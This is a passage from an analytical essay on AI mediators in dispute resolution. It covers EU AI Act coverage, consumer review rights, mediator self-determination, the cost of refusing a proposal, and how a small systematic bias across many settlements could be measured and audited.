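The AI Act therefore treats the same $14,000 figure differently depending on who receives it. The strict requirements apply if the AI sends it to an arbitrator with a legal analysis, but generally not if the AI sends the same analysis to the homeowner as a suggestion, even though she is much less likely to spot a mistake. The justification is that she can refuse a suggestion but not an award, which is a good reason only if she can tell when to refuse.

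The line between a recommendation and a decision is also less clear because a settlement becomes binding once both sides sign it. The Commission notes that EU law lets the parties have a mediated agreement made enforceable, with the same effect as a judgment. It also says that whether a procedure has legal effects depends on national law and needs checking case by case. A mediation service that routinely turned its settlements into court orders could therefore face a difficult argument about whether it was recommending or deciding.

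### Who has to comply, and when

*Who Bears Responsibility for AI in Arbitration?* (Aceris Law, 2026) describes it as unclear whether the Act would cover the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, partly because a human finalises the award. The draft guidelines suggest that the Act would cover it, because they treat systems that draft judgments as high-risk and state that human involvement can't change a system's purpose. The association is American, but the Act can apply to organisations outside the EU when people use an AI system's output inside the EU.

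Sixteen arbitration institutions, including the association's international division, objected to another part of the draft. In a joint letter described by the SCC Arbitration Institute (2026), they argued that the duties should apply to AI that helps a tribunal decide, not to AI that institutions use for administration. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) makes the same criticism.

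This distinction is sensible for an institution that uses AI to organise files. It wouldn't exempt the AI Arbitrator, which the association supplies and which drafts the award itself.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because an amendment to the Act postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new date for systems on this list as 2 December 2027.

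### A human review for consumers

Consumers may get some protection even when a proposal isn't binding. *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (European Parliament and Council, 2025) updates the rules for bodies that settle disputes between consumers and traders out of court. These rules cover bodies that only propose solutions as well as those that impose them.

If such a body uses automated means to help reach an outcome, it should tell both sides in advance. Either side should be able to ask for a review by someone at the body who has the necessary expertise, independence and impartiality. The homeowner could ask for this review of the $14,000 before she accepted it.

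This comes closer than the AI Act to dealing with the influence of a suggestion. But she has to ask for the review, and she may see no reason to if the proposal is persuasive. The reviewer could also approve the AI's figures as readily as the Polish job-centre clerks accepted their program's categories.

### Self-determination in mediation

Mediators have their own principle for protecting the parties' choice, called self-determination. The main American standards of conduct, which three professional bodies adopted in 2005, define it as a voluntary and uncoerced decision in which each party makes free and informed choices about the process and the outcome.

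This requires more than a right to refuse. A homeowner who accepts $14,000 because she doesn't know what a proper floor looks like makes a free but poorly informed choice.

A mediator can propose terms while respecting the parties' self-determination, and UNCITRAL's Model Law expressly allows it. AFCC's *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation*, from an association of family courts and professionals, put more emphasis on helping participants explore options and reach their own agreements. An AI that opens with a complete divorce settlement would fit that role poorly, even if both spouses were free to reject it.

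Recent guidance on AI relies heavily on disclosure and consent. Virginia Courts' *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* tell mediators to disclose the technology they use, get informed consent from every party and let anyone who is uncomfortable opt out. The Singapore Mediation Centre's *SMC Prompt Engineering Guide for Mediators* (2026) offers wording for such a disclosure, in which the mediator warns that AI output may contain errors and biases and promises not to treat it as the "final authority".

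The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) list ways to use AI and the safeguards that should accompany them. Slaw's *AI in Mediation* (2026) applies the guidelines and examines whether mediators can use AI without weakening qualities such as neutrality and self-determination. It stresses that much of what a mediator needs to know comes from tone, hesitation and fatigue, which don't appear in the documents.

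Singapore's wording assumes that a human mediator stands between the AI and the parties. If the AI is the mediator, nobody independently assesses its $14,000 figure before the homeowner sees it. Disclosure lets her decide whether to use the service, but doesn't help her judge whether the figure is fair.

### Undoing a settlement

If the homeowner signs and later regrets it, a court can set the settlement aside under contract law for reasons such as fraud, misrepresentation or duress (unlawful pressure), but not normally just because the mediator was persuasive.

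In *Vitakis-Valchine v. Valchine* (2001), a Florida appeals court heard a wife's claim that she had signed a divorce settlement after the mediator threatened to tell the judge she was to blame for the talks failing. Under ordinary contract law, pressure from a third party would not undo the agreement unless the husband had taken part in it or known about it. But the court held that judges could set aside a settlement from court-ordered mediation if the mediator's misconduct had produced it, and sent the case back to determine whether it had.

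A homeowner who used a private AI mediator might not benefit from that ruling, because it rested on the court's power to protect its own procedures. If the AI had falsely told her that a judge would punish her for refusing, she might have to show that the builder knew about it. Her case would be even weaker if the AI had merely overestimated what a judge would award and explained its estimate well, although the estimate might have influenced her more than a threat would have.

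She would also need evidence. Mediation is usually confidential, and after a private meeting with a human mediator, the only record may be two people's memories. An AI mediator can keep a transcript of every message, which would make pressure much easier to prove if the confidentiality rules allowed a judge to read it.

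## Does the freedom to refuse keep people in control?

A signed settlement would be hard for the homeowner to undo, so her best protection is to refuse a bad one. The right to refuse gives her real control over her own settlement if she can judge the proposal and live with the consequences of refusing it. It gives her almost no control over how an AI mediator treats thousands of other people like her.

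### The case for the claim

Many people who study or build mediation services hold some version of the claim that people stay in control if they are free to refuse. Garcia Ayala and colleagues write that mediation preserves people's autonomy because its outcomes are voluntary and non-binding. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes the Habermas Machine's statements as intended for the approval of the people involved. In Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*, Renee Jackson, whose company makes the AI mediator Adri, says that both sides vote on each proposal and can make counteroffers or change the terms at their own pace. amica, an Australian service that uses AI to suggest how separating couples should divide their property, also leaves the decision to them. Its suggestions are not legally binding, and AAP's *Why more Aussies are letting AI organise their divorce* reports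 that couples can use them as a starting point for negotiation.

Consent also lets people use information that the mediator doesn't have. Suppose the homeowner has just discovered that the builder used cheaper tiles than the contract specified. She can turn down $14,000 for that reason, whereas an arbitrator who had stopped taking evidence would rule without knowing about the tiles.

Her right to refuse also limits the damage a mediator can do. If she would rather go to trial than pay more than $16,000, a mediator can't make her pay $17,000. If a mediator often makes bad proposals, people will reject them and go to another mediator. A mistake about her limit affects only her bill.

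But this protects her only from terms worse than her fallback. The builder would take anything above $12,000, so a mediator could suggest $15,500 and both sides might accept. Each would be better off than at trial, but the builder would get $3,500 of the $4,000 the two would gain in total by settling.

### Who can afford to refuse?

The worse someone's fallback is, the worse the terms they will accept. *Fairly divide up your money and property*, a web page from amica, an online tool for separating couples, gives an example in which the tool suggests A$450,000 for one partner and A$550,000 for the other. The page says this split reflects how lawyers would handle a similar case. In *Low-cost online tool ‘amica’ assists more than 17,000 couples in separation matters*, Australia's attorney-general, Rowland, says that amica charges A$990 to draft property orders for a court to approve. Lawyers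 charge at least a few thousand dollars for such orders, and litigation costs tens of thousands.

Suppose the partner who was offered 45% thinks she has a 60% chance of getting half from a judge. Winning would gain her A$50,000, so going to court is worth A$30,000 to her on average. If it would also cost her A$30,000, she has no reason to go. If the couple had only A$200,000 to divide, the same five percentage points would be worth A$10,000, and her average gain would be A$6,000. Both couples are free to refuse the suggestion, but the poorer one can much less easily afford to challenge it in court.

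She could still reject the split without suing, because amica lets either partner change it and explain why. But if her former partner likes his 55%, he can now say that a neutral system suggested it.

People without lawyers have a further problem. Sullivan, Shack and Henry point out in *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* that people differ in how well they can spot information that is convincing but wrong. This difference can make an unbiased mediator biased. Suppose an AI's suggestions are equally likely to be $1,000 too high or $1,000 too low. The builder's lawyer gets every low figure corrected and says nothing about the high ones, while the homeowner, who has no lawyer, doesn't notice either kind of mistake. The final suggestions will then be $500 too high on average.

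The usual reply is that the mediator didn't create this inequality, and the weaker party might do even worse in court against the same lawyer. Wissler's *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* gives this some support. It reports that in earlier studies, mediated cases ended between a full win and a full loss more often than cases a judge decided, and people were more likely to comply with the mediated outcomes. Critics answered that mediation worsens imbalances between unequal parties and restricts the rights of the disadvantaged.

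A compromise can help or hurt the weaker side. A tenant who would have lost in court is better off with $600 of a $1,000 deposit, but one who was owed all of it has lost $400. Compliance with settlements is also hard to interpret, because people who expect to pay may be more willing to settle.

### What the mediator hears and passes on

After talking to both sides in private, an AI mediator might know that the builder would take $12,000 and that the homeowner would pay $16,000. It could tell the homeowner that the builder has some flexibility on price, or that he is determined to cover his costs. Both statements might be true, but she would probably make a lower offer after hearing the first. Although she can reject any price, she can't object to the mediator leaving out a fact she doesn't know.

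But the mediator needs this private knowledge to be useful. One mediator told Garcia Ayala and colleagues that people in private meetings can make admissions they wouldn't make in front of someone they distrust. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, knowing both sides' priorities seems to have helped the AI mediator suggest better trades. This kind of influence can leave both sides better off, and a mediator without any influence couldn't help them.

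Adri's makers let a human mediator see everything, including the private chats. Jackson says that someone managing hundreds of cases can leave the smooth ones alone and step in when a case stalls. This saves time, but it directs the human's attention to cases where someone refuses or hesitates. A bad proposal that both sides accepted within an hour would look like a success.

Another approach is to let people approve what the mediator passes on. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), a design study, recommends that participants control how their private comments reach the group and that an AI make clear when it moves from representing people's views to giving its own. With control over her comments, the homeowner could stop the AI from telling the builder that she needs the kitchen finished by Christmas. But she still wouldn't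 know what the AI had left out of the builder's side.

### How a suggestion can harden into a ruling

The step after mediation may not be voluntary. Lu (2022) notes in *Med-Arb and Arb-Med* that contracts now often require mediation, then arbitration if mediation fails. Under such a contract, the homeowner can refuse the $14,000 the mediator suggests but not the arbitrator's award.

Governments can also make the voluntary step compulsory. In *Increasing the use of mediation in the civil justice system* (2022), the UK Government sought views on building a free mediation session into civil claims worth up to £10,000. Compulsory mediation for small claims was then piloted, in a scheme due to run until 6 April 2026. The law firm DAC Beachcroft expected it to become permanent and perhaps to cover larger claims. People who are required to attend mediation can still refuse to settle.

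A Canadian proposal would put more pressure on people who refuse. National Magazine's *The case for court-hosted AI family mediation in Canada* argues that every family case should go through AI mediation unless the matter is urgent or someone raises a safety concern. The system would tell both spouses what a court could realistically order. If they didn't settle, a judge would receive the full record and could decide without a hearing.

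If that record included the AI's figure, the judge might start from it, and the spouse who had rejected it would have to argue against it. The figure would then work like a fact-finder's recommendation. Keeping the figure out of the judge's file would prevent this, though the spouses would still have reason to think the judge might reach a similar result.

Habit can make a voluntary procedure work more like a binding one, even when the rules stay the same. The legal scholars Welsh and Shestowsky argue that mediation has become the "new arbitration", with lawyers dominating sessions in which the mediator evaluates the case. Software can encourage a similar shift. When someone accepts amica's suggested split, the system moves it straight into the draft court order, so a couple who only click "accept" end up with the AI's terms.

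But people don't always become more deferential. Players in *Choose Your Agent* often overrode their AI adviser, and some of New York's public bodies learned to ignore fact-finders. People might also learn to ignore an AI, but only if they could tell that its suggestions were poor.

### A 3% bias in 100,000 disputes

Some biases are too small for the parties to notice. Suppose one AI model mediates 100,000 disputes over claims of $5,000 each, and its suggestions are too high by 3% of the claim, or $150. If the pass-through is 0.4, the average settlement rises by $60. That moves a total of $6 million from defendants to claimants, although both sides agreed to every settlement.

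The pass-through of 0.4 is an assumption. Rough estimates from Dickinson and Hunnicutt's experiment are 0.27 with an arbitrator, which would give a total of about $4 million, and 0.09 without one, which would give about $1.4 million.

A bias of 3% is plausible. Sullivan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that suggests a salary of $79,375 for a lawyer with a name like Tamika and $82,485 for one with a name like Todd, a difference of about 4%. An AI mediator could also favour people who write well. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that a model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. Adri's instructions tell it to disregard demographic information, but a model can pick up similar information from how someone writes.

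Nobody could detect a $150 bias in a single case, because two careful mediators might easily differ by $500 over the same loose tiles. But a company that brought 10,000 of these claims would gain $600,000, while each of its customers would lose $60, less than the price of an hour of legal advice.

Human mediators have biases too, but these partly cancel out if they don't all lean the same way. The table compares the AI with 1,000 human mediators who handle 100 disputes each. Every human also has a 3% bias, but half the time it favours the other side.

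| | One AI suggests | One AI issues binding rulings | 1,000 humans suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in each figure | $150 | $150 | $150, in either direction |
| Pass-through | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Change in each outcome | $60 | $150 | $60, in either direction |
| Typical total over 100,000 disputes | $6 million | $15 million | About $190,000, in either direction |

The human mediators' total is small because their mistakes offset one another, which doesn't help the individuals who lost $60. The total would be larger if the mediators had all learned the same habits at the same school.

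The middle column supports people who want AI to suggest rather than rule. With the same bias, binding rulings would move two and a half times as much money, and a human reviewing each draft would be no more likely to notice a $150 difference than the parties are. Binding decisions by humans also have patterns that nobody agreed to. *No Surprises Act arbitrators vary in provider win rates and payments* finds that the results of disputes over American medical bills differ between arbitrators. A single AI would remove that variation, but every case would have the same bias.

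The homeowner therefore controls whether to sign one settlement, but not the pattern of settlements across the 100,000 disputes. That pattern depends on who trains the model, who writes its instructions and which cases it handles, and the people in the disputes have no say in any of that. Changing mediators won't help if the new one runs on the same model. Even if each person chooses freely and sensibly, together they could produce a result that most of them would reject if they saw it.

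### Preparing people to refuse

Designers can help people recognise a bad proposal, for example by asking both sides for their positions before showing them anything. The homeowner might write down privately that $12,500 seems fair. If she is later about to sign for $15,500, she can ask herself what changed her mind.

She should do this before she talks to the AI, because Bergen and Kraus found that a private conversation alone could change how much people cared about the issues. The Habermas Machine also collects opinions first, but every participant wrote one, so the experiments don't show how much this step protected them from the AI's influence.

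A mediator could also offer several settlements. The homeowner might choose between paying $14,000 now, paying $15,000 over a year, or paying $17,000 after the builder re-lays the floor. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* suggests letting people accept an AI's contribution, put it off or dismiss it. Putting it off would help someone who feels rushed. But a choice of settlements won't remove a bias they all share. If every option costs the homeowner $150 too much, she will overpay whichever she picks.

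Reasons help when people can check them. If the AI says that it took $4,500 off the bill for the floor and $1,500 for the tiles, the homeowner can ask a tiler about the second figure. A general statement that $14,000 reflects similar cases gives her nothing to check, but may still make her more willing to accept that amount. In Park's experiment, a general explanation had this effect when the mediator was a chatbot.

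A second AI could look for mistakes in the first one's reasoning. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* cites a 2022 study in which AI criticism helped people find more flaws in written summaries. This is encouraging, but finding a flaw in a summary is probably easier than finding one in the price of a floor. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes planned trials with a Los Angeles court that will test AI error checks and referrals to legal help for tenants without lawyers. Those trials should provide better evidence because the tenants could lose their homes.

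Independent advice is the traditional remedy. Under the Canadian proposal, either spouse could have a lawyer in the background to review every suggestion. A lawyer checks amica's suggested splits on behalf of the service, but doesn't advise either partner on whether to accept them.

AI could make advice cheaper, but the advice might not be independent. The Legal Services Commission of South Australia offers amicaone, which gives one former partner an estimated split without involving the other. This could help that person prepare. But if the two then use amica and see a similar figure, the person who used amicaone may take it as confirmation, even though both figures may contain the same mistake.

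AI advice can also make people refuse too often. Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* reports lawyers' complaints that AI gives their clients unrealistic expectations and makes cases harder to settle. Jackson has so far declined to have Adri assess the strength of a case, partly because language models tend to give everyone an optimistic view of their chances. If an adviser told both the builder and the homeowner that they were sure to win, they would refuse more often without having better reasons to.

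### Making refusal cheaper

Good advice doesn't help people much if they can't afford to act on it. Suppose the homeowner expects a judge to order her to pay $12,000. If a trial would cost her $4,000, she is better off accepting any settlement below $16,000. If a quick hearing would cost her $300, she can reject anything above $12,300. The cheaper hearing protects her from a suggestion of $14,000, even if she never learns how the mediator arrived at it.

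The drawback is that fewer disputes may settle, as bargaining experiments by Farber and colleagues suggest. A court that made refusal cheap would need enough judges or arbitrators to hear the extra cases.

Whether people see each other's answers also affects how easy it is to refuse. Human mediators usually keep each side's answer to a proposal secret, but Adri shows each side how the other voted. If the builder has accepted $14,000, the homeowner learns that he would take that much, and she can try offering $13,000. But he will also know that she rejected the deal, which could be uncomfortable in a divorce or a dispute between neighbours. If he foresees her lower offer, he may reject $14,000 himself, even though he would have been happy with it.

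### When the mediator may later rule

People have more to fear from refusing if the mediator will then decide the case. Supporters of combined procedures see this as an advantage. The American Arbitration Association's *Med + Arb* explains that the original idea was to make people take mediation more seriously.

In *Third-Party Intervention*, McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt (1987) tested the idea in real disputes at a community mediation centre. They randomly assigned people to one of three procedures, which differed in what happened if the talks failed: the session ended, the mediator issued a ruling, or someone who had not attended the session issued one.

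People whose mediator could rule did more to solve the problem, and were less hostile and competitive, than people whose session would end without a ruling. People with a separate arbitrator fell in between, and their mediators were less involved than those in the other two groups.

Giving the mediator power to rule improved how people behaved, perhaps because they wanted to impress the person who would soon judge them. That same wish could make them accept terms they disliked, but the experiment's measures of behaviour don't show whether they also gave in more on price. Separating the two roles seems to have reduced cooperation and the mediator's effort, though an AI mediator might work just as hard when another system would make the ruling.

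IZA World of Labor concludes from laboratory tests that the most helpful procedures put a non-binding stage before any binding one. But an arbitrator can also hear the case and write the ruling first, seal it in an envelope and then mediate. If the two sides settle, nobody opens the envelope.

Wolters Kluwer's *'Switching hats'* describes a 2002 experiment that compared mediating first with arbitrating first in disputes between individuals, between teams, and between an individual and a team. People settled more often during mediation when arbitration came first, and their settlements brought them a higher joint benefit.

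This order also partly protects the right to refuse, because the homeowner can reject the mediator's suggestion without worrying that he will punish her in the award, which he has already written. What she tells him in private can't affect the award either. But she may take his suggestion of $14,000 as a hint about what is in the envelope. Wolters Kluwer notes that such hints could push people into settling, and that the cost of the arbitration is wasted if they settle.

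AI could reduce both problems if one model wrote a sealed award from the documents at low cost and a second model, which had never seen the award, handled the talks.

*Ku-ring-gai Council v Ichor Constructions* (2018), an Australian case that Wolters Kluwer also describes, shows how much refusal can hurt the parties when the same person mediates and arbitrates. After twelve days of hearings, the arbitrator got the parties' consent to mediate over a lunch break. He told their lawyers that he was very busy and would need months to decide, and proposed that both sides drop their claims and pay their own costs. They refused, and he resumed the arbitration that afternoon.

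The court found that the lunchtime proposal counted as mediation. Australian law requires the parties to consent in writing again before a mediator can go back to being the arbitrator, and they had not done so, so he could not continue. The parties were free to refuse the proposal, and the law protected them from a ruling by the person whose proposal they had just rejected. But they also lost their arbitrator after twelve days of hearings.

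### Auditing the pattern

None of these safeguards would reveal a $150 bias across 100,000 disputes. Someone would have to look for it in many cases at once and measure both the bias and how far settlements follow it.

To measure pass-through, a provider could add $100 to the AI's suggestion in half of its disputes, chosen at random, and subtract $100 in the other half. With a pass-through of 0.4, settlements in the two halves would differ by $80 on average. If settlements have a standard deviation of about $1,000, testing 10,000 disputes would put the pass-through between roughly 0.2 and 0.6. Testing all 100,000 would narrow that to between 0.34 and 0.46, while 100 disputes would be too few to give a useful estimate.

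The provider would also have to count the disputes that didn't settle, because the higher suggestions could drive away the most stubborn defendants. And it should ask for people's consent, because the test would change a typical settlement by $40, although it would favour each side equally often.

A high pass-through isn't a problem if the suggestions are good, so the audit also has to test the suggestions. An auditor could give the AI pairs of files that differ only in a name or a style of writing, as in the salary example. The Canadian proposal calls for public audits that compare results by gender, income and region. These could reveal that the system treats some groups worse than others, but they would miss a bias that added 3% for every claimant. To find that, an auditor could ask judges to value a sample of the same cases. If the AI and the judges typically differed by $1,000 on a single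 case, 400 cases would usually be enough to detect an average difference of $150. This test would miss the bias if the judges shared it.

Outsiders can do little of this without the provider's help, since only the provider can vary the suggestions. Even studying past decisions can be difficult. *No Surprises Act arbitrators vary in provider win rates and payments* needed a freedom-of-information request to identify the arbitrators who had decided half a million medical billing cases.
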